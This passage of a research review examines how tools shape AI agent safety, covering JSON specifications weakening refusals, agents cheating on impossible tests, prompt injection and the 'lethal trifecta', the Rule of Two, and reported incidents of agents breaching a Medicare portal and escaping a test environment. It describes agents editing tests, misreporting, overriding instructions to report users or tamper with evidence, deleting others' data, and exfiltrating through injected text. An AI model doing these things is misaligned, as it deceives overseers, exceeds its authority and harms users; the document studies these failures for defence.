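| Same specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON, with nonsense words as the content | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

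The JSON specifications caused most of the drop in scores. Rewriting them as plain text reversed much of it, even though the text still described what each tool did. Keeping the JSON format but replacing the content with nonsense words helped little or not at all, so the format mattered more than the meaning. Length did not cause the drop, because a chat prompt of similar length scored between 0.867 and 0.916.

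Pan and colleagues then calculated the average change that JSON made to Llama's activations and subtracted some of it while the model was answering. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 5% to 48%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting more produced mostly unusable output. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches models to associate JSON with taking action. If so, just describing a tool to a model could make it less cautious, even before it calls the tool.

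They built a safeguard based on this finding. The model first reads the request with plain-text descriptions of the tools and judges whether the request is safe. The ordinary agent, which uses JSON specifications, runs only if the request passes this check. On a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, the safeguard raised the average refusal rate of four models from 24% to 71%. The same check with JSON descriptions raised the rate to 45%, so part of the gain came from asking the model to judge the request first.

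| Model | Refusals, with a safety check in JSON | Refusals, with a safety check in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 57% |

The two small open models did far better with plain text than with JSON, and Gemini did modestly better, while GPT-5.4-mini did better with JSON. The format effect may well be limited to weaker models, or to those with less safety training for agents, but two commercial models are too few to tell.

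Exposure cannot be the whole explanation for small open models, because changing only the format of a prompt changed both their internal state and their conduct. The explanation is less clear for the most capable commercial models, because outside researchers generally cannot inspect their activations and must rely on behaviour and written reasoning. That evidence, such as the large effect of a safety reminder on GPT-5.2, fits changed understanding best but does not rule out the other two explanations.

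### Browsers, files and messages

Some kinds of tool may be riskier than others, but the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues do not establish which. Depending on the model, 59% to 75% of runs were unsafe on tasks that involved web browsing, and 45% to 70% on tasks that involved messaging. For tools that handle files and code, the rates reached about 74%. These ranges overlap too much to rank the tools. Each tool also came with different tasks, so the figures do not show what would happen if the same agent did the same job with another tool.

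The errors themselves differed more clearly. Long pages and login problems seemed to distract browsing agents from signs of danger. One agent shared confidential files without checking who was entitled to them. In a command-line task, most models ran a script that deleted files without reading it first. Agents with a messaging tool gave large discounts to persuasive customers who didn't qualify, much as Claudius did in Anthropic's shop.

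Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks where the user openly wanted something harmful, and in 86% of tasks where the user meant well but an unsafe shortcut was available. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent the second kind of failure, because the request itself is harmless.

These rates exclude the 35% to 49% of runs in which the agent failed before it reached the dangerous part of the task. A better tool could therefore increase harm without making the agent any less careful. GPT-4o failed early in 45% of tasks and behaved unsafely in 66% of the rest, or 36% of all tasks. If better tools cut early failures to 10% and nothing else changed, it would behave unsafely in 59% of all tasks.

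The true rates may be higher. Human reviewers checked 100 of GPT-4o's runs and found 72% of them unsafe, twice as many as the language model judge did.

### Agents that report their users

An agent that finds evidence of wrongdoing can contact the authorities only if it has a way to reach them. Willison gave Claude Opus 4 incriminating documents and simulated tools for writing to a log and sending email. The model wrote a detailed log entry, then tried to email the US Food and Drug Administration and a second address at the US health department. Without the email tool, it could have recorded its concerns but not sent them to anyone outside. This single run shows only that such behaviour is possible.

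*Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* covers 128 scenarios from 16 regulated fields. Open-source models with safety training overrode their instructions in up to 47.7% of cases. Some reported wrongdoing, and others sent data out or tampered with evidence.

In these cases, the models seem to have acted on values they learned in safety training, such as protecting the public, that conflicted with the organisation's instructions. Weakened refusal is a poor explanation for this behaviour, and more safety training of the same kind might make it more common. Whether an unauthorised report is harmful depends on the facts, but an agent usually sees only some of the documents and may be wrong about what they prove.

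An agent might be less likely to contact outsiders if it had an approved way to raise a concern. Willison's test doesn't support this, since Claude used the log and still sent the emails, but a log entry may have seemed unlikely to reach anyone. In tests of cheating, models cheated much less when they could hand the problem to a person.

### Cheating when the tests are within reach

An agent can cheat by rewriting a test only if it has permission to change the file. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this by making programming tasks impossible, altering the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other.

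Zhong and colleagues then changed the agents' access to the tests:

- Full access let agents read and edit the tests.
- Read-only access stopped them from editing the tests, which helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly in that way. Other methods still worked. An agent could write code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it expected.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

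The drop in cheating under read-only access fits exposure well, because the restriction removed one way to cheat and left the others. Hiding the tests removed an opportunity and also gave the agents less reason to cheat, because they could no longer see that the tests and the instructions disagreed.

On tasks from real software projects, agents also cheated more in a scaffold with a Python tool and a text editor than in one that only ran shell commands. With the extra tools, they solved more of the possible tasks too. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly in scaffolds with tools, and that a similar setup therefore brings out habits from training. Pan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the effect of JSON.

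Giving an agent another option can also make it safer, at least when that option is an honest way to end the task. In the standard setup, agents had instructions to stop if they found a faulty test, but the scaffold repeatedly reported that their work had failed and prompted them to try again. Zhong and colleagues added a way to end the task by flagging it for a human. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

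Models differ widely in conduct even when they have the same access. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

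| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra while keeping every tool might therefore reduce cheating more than keeping Gemini and tightening its permissions. Gray Swan did not vary the agents' access, so its results cannot confirm this. The low cheating rates may also not carry over to other work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models on cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent searches for a hidden piece of text within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs each.

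Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

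## Dangers that arise only from combinations of tools

Some harms require more than one tool, so an agent that handles each tool safely on its own can still be dangerous when it has several. An office assistant's job may include reading salary files and sending email, but an assistant that can do both can also email the salary files to a stranger. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of agent security, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that each call may look harmless while the whole sequence is unsafe.

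### Why the risks of single tools do not add up

Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to send out a confidential file. Several things have to go wrong together:

P(leak) = P(attacker's text reaches the agent) × P(agent obeys it) × P(agent can open the file) × P(agent can send it out)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the agent has no way to send anything out, the last factor is zero and so is the product. Adding a tool that raises this factor to nearly one raises the risk from zero to almost the product of the other factors, although the same tool would leak nothing in an agent with no secrets. Similarly, adding a payment tool raised the refund agent's success rate from zero to about 50%.

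Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version. The proof uses rules of the form "an agent that has all of these abilities also gets that one". The closure of a set of abilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. The smallest example has two harmless abilities, a and b, one forbidden ability, f, and a rule that a and b together give f:

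cl({a}) = {a}

cl({b}) = {b}

cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}

Each ability passes a safety check alone, but the two together fail it. The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. A company can therefore approve every component separately and still have no guarantee that the whole system is safe.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how common risky pairs of skills are. Skills are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend a coding agent. They downloaded 1,520 of them from a public registry and used a scanner to label each one with abilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network, and look for ten forbidden combinations. Individually, 651 skills passed, but the scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills.

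Most of the flags were false alarms, because Wang and colleagues had set the scanner to miss as few risks as possible. A human reviewer checked a sample of 200 flags, and after weighting, about 18% were real risks. With one further assumption, this implies that roughly 4% of all pairs, or 8,600 pairs in a single registry, carry risks that checking each skill separately could never find.

A risky pair of tools makes harm possible, but whether a model uses it depends largely on the model's own tendencies. Wang and colleagues directly asked three Claude models to download and run a suspicious program. Haiku 4.5 made at least the first forbidden call in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, models complied most often with no skills installed, probably because the agents could already run commands.

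### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in a web page, file or tool result and wrongly follows it as an instruction. The attacker can be someone other than the user, who is often the victim. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get the model to ignore its safeguards.

The weakness arises because the scaffold joins the owner's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email into one sequence of tokens, from which the model predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with attacks on databases. Database software can prevent these attacks by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model has no such internal boundary, so developers may never be able to rule out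 prompt injection completely.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three properties that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes are fair evidence for the theory, because the models presumably still followed injected instructions but could no longer send out the data they found.

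Filters that try to recognise malicious text are less dependable. If a filter stops 95% of attacks, an attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attackers also learn from their failures. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks that could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

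### Where the office assistant can first leak

The table shows which of Willison's three properties the office assistant has after gaining each of its four tools.

| Latest tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web browsing | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the owner limits which addresses it can open |
| Sending email | Yes | Yes | Yes, to anyone |
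| A shell | Yes, now including the computer's files | Yes | Yes, and programs may add further routes |

The inbox alone has two of the properties, because it holds the owner's correspondence and anybody can write to it. An injected instruction could already make a summary misleading, for instance by presenting a false invoice as genuine. But the assistant could not send the correspondence to the attacker unless its replies loaded outside images or contained links that the owner might click, both of which Willison counts as ways to leak data.

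The leak becomes possible with the second tool, the browser, because opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and that request can carry information. Someone judging the tools by their names would probably think of browsing as reading and expect the danger to start with the third tool, which sends email. That would be right only if the owner had limited the browser to a fixed list of trusted addresses.

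The email tool makes it easier for the assistant to leak data and also lets it send fraudulent messages in the owner's name. The shell exposes more files, may provide more ways to send data out, and lets the assistant destroy data as well as reveal it.

Removing any one of the three properties closes the path, at a price:

- Without untrusted content, the assistant reads mail only from approved senders and opens only approved sites. It can't help with a new customer's first message, and an attacker who takes over an approved account still gets in.
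- Without private data, the assistant works from an empty mailbox. It can do public research but not manage the owner's correspondence.
- Without a way out, it writes drafts for the owner to send, and neither the browser nor the shell can contact unapproved addresses.

The owner has to remove one of the three properties, and removing one tool may not be enough. If the owner took away the email tool after the fourth step, the agent could still send data out through the browser or the shell. A single tool can also supply all three properties. Willison's example is an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The server could read public problem reports that anyone can write, open private projects, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

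### The confused deputy

A related problem in computer security is the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Engineers at Tymshare wanted their compiler to save usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own folder, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

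Hardy stresses that the code for writing debugging notes was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the engineers added a permission elsewhere. The same can happen to an agent when its owner adds a tool, even if the agent's model and instructions stay the same.

Later writers apply the term to agents differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits it to cases where a genuine user gets something that only the agent may access. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up with its own access to the personnel database. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to cases where injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose.

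Prompt injection is a way of giving an agent instructions, and the confused deputy is a misuse of authority that may follow. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. The salary request involves no injection, and an injected instruction that only spoils a summary involves no special authority.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could repair Tymshare's compiler by making it specify whose authority it was using for each file, but nobody can make a model reliably keep track of whose instructions it is following, so the limits have to come from ordinary software around it. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion involving Willison, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant summarising a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger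 do.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

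An agent that needs all three should not work on its own; a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta modeled the rule on one from Google's Chromium browser project. Chromium's developers may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*).

Property C is broader than Willison's third property because it covers deletions, payments and other changes as well as leaks. Meta gives three examples. A travel assistant has A and B, so a person confirms each booking. A web researcher has A and C, so it runs in a browser that isn't logged in to anything. A programming agent inside a company has B and C, so filters keep out text from unknown authors.

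An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. The office assistant could research a supplier on the open web, then lose its connection to the outside before it opens the owner's contracts. The connection then has to stay off, because the context window may hold both the attacker's text and the private data, and restoring the connection would give the attacker a way to get the data out.

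Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, who helped write the rule, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on someone correctly judging which systems are sensitive.

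Human approval is a weaker safeguard than the rule suggests. Many useful assistants need all three properties, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them. Meta itself mentions users who blindly confirm a warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation describe what the action will actually do outside the system. If it names the attachment to be sent and the recipients, the owner has details to judge that a bare "continue?" doesn't provide.

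Considering only one session at a time leaves another gap. Suppose the assistant reads a malicious web page on Monday and saves part of it in a notes file. On Tuesday it reads the notes in a session that supposedly has no untrusted content. Jing and colleagues describe research in which injected text persisted in an agent's memory after the original interaction. The owner would have to treat the notes file as untrusted too, along with anything else the assistant wrote on Monday.

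The rule also does not address an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. It is best seen as a minimum requirement for defending against one kind of attack. It has an advantage over a filter because an owner can check an agent's access in advance but cannot predict every way of wording an attack.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

New tools can make an agent's mistakes more harmful without making them more frequent. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a shop charged a customer twice. If it can only read records, it puts a false sentence in a report. If it can draft a refund for approval, a colleague may lose a few minutes. If it can make payments, the shop loses the money unless the customer agrees to return it.

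An agent that makes this mistake in 1% of cases will make it ten times in 1,000. If each mistake takes a minute to correct, they take ten minutes in total. If each one instead results in a $200 refund that is never recovered, they cost $2,000, even though the agent is as accurate as before.

*SafeToolBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging tool calls before they run, argues that most high-risk calls, such as money transfers, are irreversible. A safety check that works by running the call would therefore come too late. Su and colleagues list "irreversible tool chains" among the failures that come with greater autonomy. A chain of calls is harder to undo than one call because later steps may depend on the faulty one.

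OpenAI said that when GPT-5.6 deleted users' home folders in July 2026, the usual cause was a mistake with a single variable. If the agent had only listed the folder's contents, the same error would have produced an unexpected list of files. No attacker was involved and no data left the computer, so an owner could have followed the Rule of Two and still lost everything in the folder.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the surroundings as well as the tool. Deleting a home folder is only a nuisance if there is a recent backup. But nobody can make the recipient of leaked data forget it, so a leak can be irreversible even when every tool involved only reads and sends data.

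### Tools on the list and systems within reach

An owner who checks an agent's list of tools may still misjudge what the agent can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the permission settings of three programming agents with what each could bring about. It listed 599 security-relevant outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a password file, and worked out which participants could achieve each one.

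OpenCode, one of the three, has a planning mode that restricts its file-editing tool. The agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode, because it had a shell that could reach the same files. The planning mode of Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, removed the shell, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

In Codex, switching to full access raised the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but the share the agent could achieve without a reviewer's agreement rose from 53% to 100%. Chen and colleagues measured what each setup permits, so their results don't show how often an agent would cause these outcomes.

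The gap between the access an agent is given and the access it can get is wider on the internet, where other people's computers may have weaknesses it can find. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. Three other government systems might also be affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

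The agent had no private account or password for the portal. A list of its tools would probably have included web access or a command line, but certainly not Medicare. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the non-public files were among its reachable capabilities, although nobody had intended them to be.

SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that a month later, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the incident in August.

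Outsiders may also exploit the access that a company deliberately gave its agent. Suppose thieves study a firm for months and then hijack an AI tool that its staff use. The tool would be a confused deputy in the broad sense, a trusted program working for outsiders. The thieves would need no AI of their own, so the hijacked tool might be the only new part of the theft.

Such a theft may not depend on what is new about it. The thieves might have found a human employee or an ordinary program with the same access, so the firm would have to limit that access anyway. It should still count its own agents among the ways into its systems, even if its attackers never use AI.

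### From incidents to rates

The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches show that such failures can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often. Calculating a rate would also require the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong.

The known cases are not a fair sample either. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Without that review, the breach might have stayed unknown. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a public inbox. It has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays by the government.

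Companies largely choose what to publish about their own agents. Willison notes that OpenAI introduced its framework for reporting misbehaviour with six reports covering six months. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The total depends on what OpenAI has reviewed and released, so its growth is poor evidence that agents were behaving worse by the autumn.

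Collections by outsiders, such as the 30 posts Willison had tagged "lethal-trifecta" by September 2026, have a different bias. They overstate how easily attacks work, because researchers seldom write up failed attacks and suppliers often fix weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them. Such collections may also miss thefts that nobody noticed, but they are still useful for finding dangerous combinations, since a single working attack shows that a combination is dangerous.

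## Experiments that isolate the effect of a tool

To measure how much a tool changes an agent's behaviour, a tester must control what changes and count every run. The simplest experiment adds one tool and keeps everything else the same. More demanding experiments can also show which part of the tool mattered, whether the result holds for other models, and what happens when tools are combined.

### The same tasks with and without a tool

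In a paired evaluation, the same model attempts the same tasks under two conditions that differ in one respect, such as whether it has a web browser. The tester then compares the results task by task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains why this is more precise than comparing two averages. If x and y are the scores under the two conditions, the variance of the average difference over n tasks is

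Var(average difference) = (variance of x + variance of y − 2 × covariance of x and y) / n

Some tasks are hard with or without the browser, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together across tasks. This positive covariance reduces the variance of the difference between them. A tester who treats the two sets of results as unrelated samples loses this advantage.

The two runs in a pair need the same starting files, time limit, permissions and scoring. In one of Jarmak's planned experiments, only one of the two conditions altered the code repository before the agent saw it. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because tasks with the same label were no longer the same.

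Running each condition only once can also mislead. Jarmak found that one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a small group of tasks, and by 0.300 on one of them. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and the lead on that task had disappeared. Jarmak also cites an analysis of 60,000 runs on a programming benchmark, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a three-point gain from a new tool could easily be noise.

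An agent that never calls a tool cannot benefit from its results. In a trial run of one task in Jarmak's benchmark, the agent worked for 41 turns without using the tool under test, although the task had seemed ideal. The two conditions were effectively the same, so Jarmak removed the task from the comparison. Testers should set the rule for such removals before they look at the outcomes, or they may drop the tasks that contradict the result they want.

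In a safety test, dropping every run in which the agent did not call the tool would remove many of the safe runs, because leaving the tool alone may be the right decision. The same problem affected Cartagena and Teixeira's comparison of Claude with other models. A tool can also change an agent's behavior without being called, as Pan and colleagues found when JSON descriptions alone weakened refusals. A better approach is to use trial runs to choose tasks that give the agent an occasion to use the tool, and then to keep every run of those tasks.

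A paired evaluation measures the total effect of adding the tool for one model on one set of tasks, but the average can hide changes on individual tasks. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks both with and without the tool, the tool may have changed nothing, or it may have helped the agent complete 15 tasks it had failed and made it fail 15 it had completed. Jarmak describes a study of nearly 6,000 runs in which the best sets of added instructions helped mainly by causing fewer new failures, which the net change in success did not show. Testers should therefore report gains and losses separately.

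### Removing a tool

In a tool ablation, the tester removes one tool from the complete agent and measures what changes. The result can differ from adding the same tool to an agent that has no others, because the remaining tools may make up for the missing one.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests run jointly by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. In the cybersecurity part, two unnamed models, labelled E and F, tried to solve hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench. They normally had one tool for running shell commands and another for running Python programs, and the testers disabled one tool at a time. Both the shell and Python stayed installed on the machine, and the prompt still listed both tools as available.

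Performance declined only slightly overall, though Model E did noticeably worse without the shell tool. The agents found substitutes, running shell commands from inside Python programs when they lost the shell tool and starting Python from the shell when they lost the Python tool. Without the shell tool, Model F also used a text editor nearly twice as often, and Model E used one seven times as often.

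On Intercode, removing the Python tool increased token use by 604 million (13-fold) for Model E and 372 million (120-fold) for Model F. A test that recorded only success would have missed the largest effect. Some of the increase may have come from the misleading prompt rather than the substitutes, since the agents sometimes kept calling the missing tool. The small drop in success is also less impressive on Cybench, where the models solved only about 10% and 8% of the puzzles to begin with, so their success rates could not fall far.

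The testers removed a tool for calling Python from the agents' list but left Python installed on the machine. Their result shows that the agents could manage without that tool, but not how they would have done without Python itself. Seah and colleagues recommend stronger interventions, such as uninstalling Python or blocking shell commands from within Python.

The same mistake would be more serious in a safety test. If the office assistant still leaked files through its shell after losing its email tool, a tester might wrongly conclude that email was harmless. Before running an ablation, the tester should try to do the removed tool's job using only the agent's remaining tools.

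An attack can also still work after some of its parts are removed. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on harmless requests whose supporting skills contained attacks. In some cases they deleted the files that accompanied a malicious skill but kept its written instructions. Attacks that depended on working code in those files became much less successful, but others lost less of their effect because the instructions alone could be enough for the attack to work.

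### What a tool does and what it shows

An ablation can also remove more than the tester intended, because many tools both perform actions and give the agent information. For example, a file editor displays files as well as changing them, so an agent that loses it may fail because it cannot make the change or because it cannot see what needs changing.

Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, separated these two effects in an agent that answers business questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The agent works with a vocabulary of business terms, while the database's tables and columns may have quite different names. It has three tools:

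- A vocabulary tool lists the business terms but not the names used in the database.
- A translator turns a structured request in business terms into SQL.
- An execution tool runs the agent's final query and ends the task.

The prompt forbids the agent from looking up database names directly, so the agent can see them only in the translator's output. Removing the translator therefore deprives the agent of both the translation and its only way to see the names.

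To separate the two, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the translator with a read-only lookup. For each business term, the lookup returns the matching table and column, but it writes no SQL. They compared the full agent, the agent with the lookup, and the agent with neither. The effect of an ordinary ablation then splits into two parts:

full − neither = (full − lookup) + (lookup − neither)

The first bracket is the effect of the translation when the agent can see the same names with or without it. The second is the effect of seeing the names. Khoeurn and colleagues used 332 tasks, 135 on the database system SQLite and 197 on BigQuery, and ran each condition three times. In the table, the first three columns of figures are success rates and the last three are differences in percentage points.

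| Model and database | Full agent | Lookup | Neither | Ablation effect | Translation | Seeing names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with coded names | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 59.5% | 64.2% | 51.6% | +7.9 | −4.7 | +12.6 |
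| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0% | 57.9% | 9.6% | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite | 15.6% | 20.7% | 16.8% | −1.2 | −5.2 | +4.0 |

For Gemini on BigQuery, seeing the names raised success by 24.9 points and the translation lowered it by 18.3. An ordinary ablation measures only the net difference of 6.6 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so a tester might wrongly conclude that the translator hardly matters.

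The third row shows the opposite mistake. Khoeurn and colleagues replaced every table and column name in the SQLite databases with a meaningless code, so the agent could no longer guess names from the business terms. With neither the translator nor the lookup, Gemini's success rate fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. An ordinary ablation would now make the translator look indispensable because the names it revealed had become harder to get elsewhere, even though the translation itself was no more useful than before. Gemini still did 8.4 points better with the lookup than with the translator.

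The split is valid only if the lookup and the translator reveal about the same information. Khoeurn and colleagues checked this by counting the column names the agent had seen before its final query. With Gemini on SQLite, the agent had seen an average of 19.7 column names in both conditions, including 90% of the columns it needed with the translator and 92% with the lookup.

The translator caused failures mainly because the agent spent effort on it and then wrote the SQL itself. On BigQuery, Gemini solved about 42 tasks per run with the lookup that it failed with the translator. In about 26 of these, it made successful translator calls and then wrote a wrong query by hand. Another 11 failures came after a request that used one of the translator's broken definitions. Qwen3.5-27B more often ran out of its 20 permitted calls.

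Until Khoeurn and colleagues repaired it, a fault in the scaffold made the translator appear better than the lookup for Qwen3.5-27B. The model often left out a closing bracket when it sent a long query, and the scaffold rejected the call. This happened more often with the lookup because the agent had to write every query itself.

The size of these effects depends on one agent, one family of tasks and this translator, which had known defects. The lookup also came with a different prompt, but when Khoeurn and colleagues cut the detailed advice from both prompts, the translator's disadvantage on SQLite grew from 8.4 points to 12.3, so the advice did not cause the disadvantage. Three of the four researchers had presented this agent in an earlier paper, which makes their result against its main component more credible.

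Zhang and colleagues' dummy calculator reverses this design by keeping the procedure of a tool call and withholding the result. The read-only substitute could also help in safety tests. If an assistant behaves badly after gaining a mailbox tool, testers could swap in a version that can read messages but not send or delete them, to see how much of the change comes from what the assistant reads.

### Crossing models with scaffolds and tools

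None of these comparisons shows whether a tool affects another model in the same way. A crossed experiment tests this by running every model with every scaffold or set of tools. Jin and colleagues did this for some of their agents, and the table gives the share of 155 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | In Codex | In Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 33.5% | 16.8 points |
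| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 34.2% | −0.7 points |

A tester who ran only GLM-5.1 would conclude that Codex is much less safe, while one who ran only MiniMax-M2.7 would conclude that the scaffold makes no difference. The gap between the two differences, 17.5 points, is called an interaction. If the runs were independent, the interaction's margin of error would be about 15 points, compared with 11 for the GLM-5.1 difference alone, because it combines the noise of four rates instead of two.

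The best-known crossed data for agents come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tracks models, scaffolds and benchmarks as separate dimensions. Its first results covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger version with 29,923 runs and 13 scaffolds. They wanted to know whether a ranking of models would survive a change of tasks or scaffolds, and measured this with a score between 0 and 1:

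reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T and S measure how much the models' relative performance varies across tasks and across scaffolds, respectively, and E is the remaining noise. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the noise term but leaves S/s unchanged. For example, if M and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks there are. A third scaffold would raise the limit to 0.75.

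Hardy and colleagues estimated that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.935 or above. The leaderboard is therefore a good guide for choosing among the agents it tested, but it is a poor guide to which model would work best in a different scaffold.

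Each benchmark had at most three scaffolds, and most had only two, so some of these estimates are very uncertain. For example, the agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. Many combinations of model and scaffold are also missing, so a statistical model has to fill the gaps.

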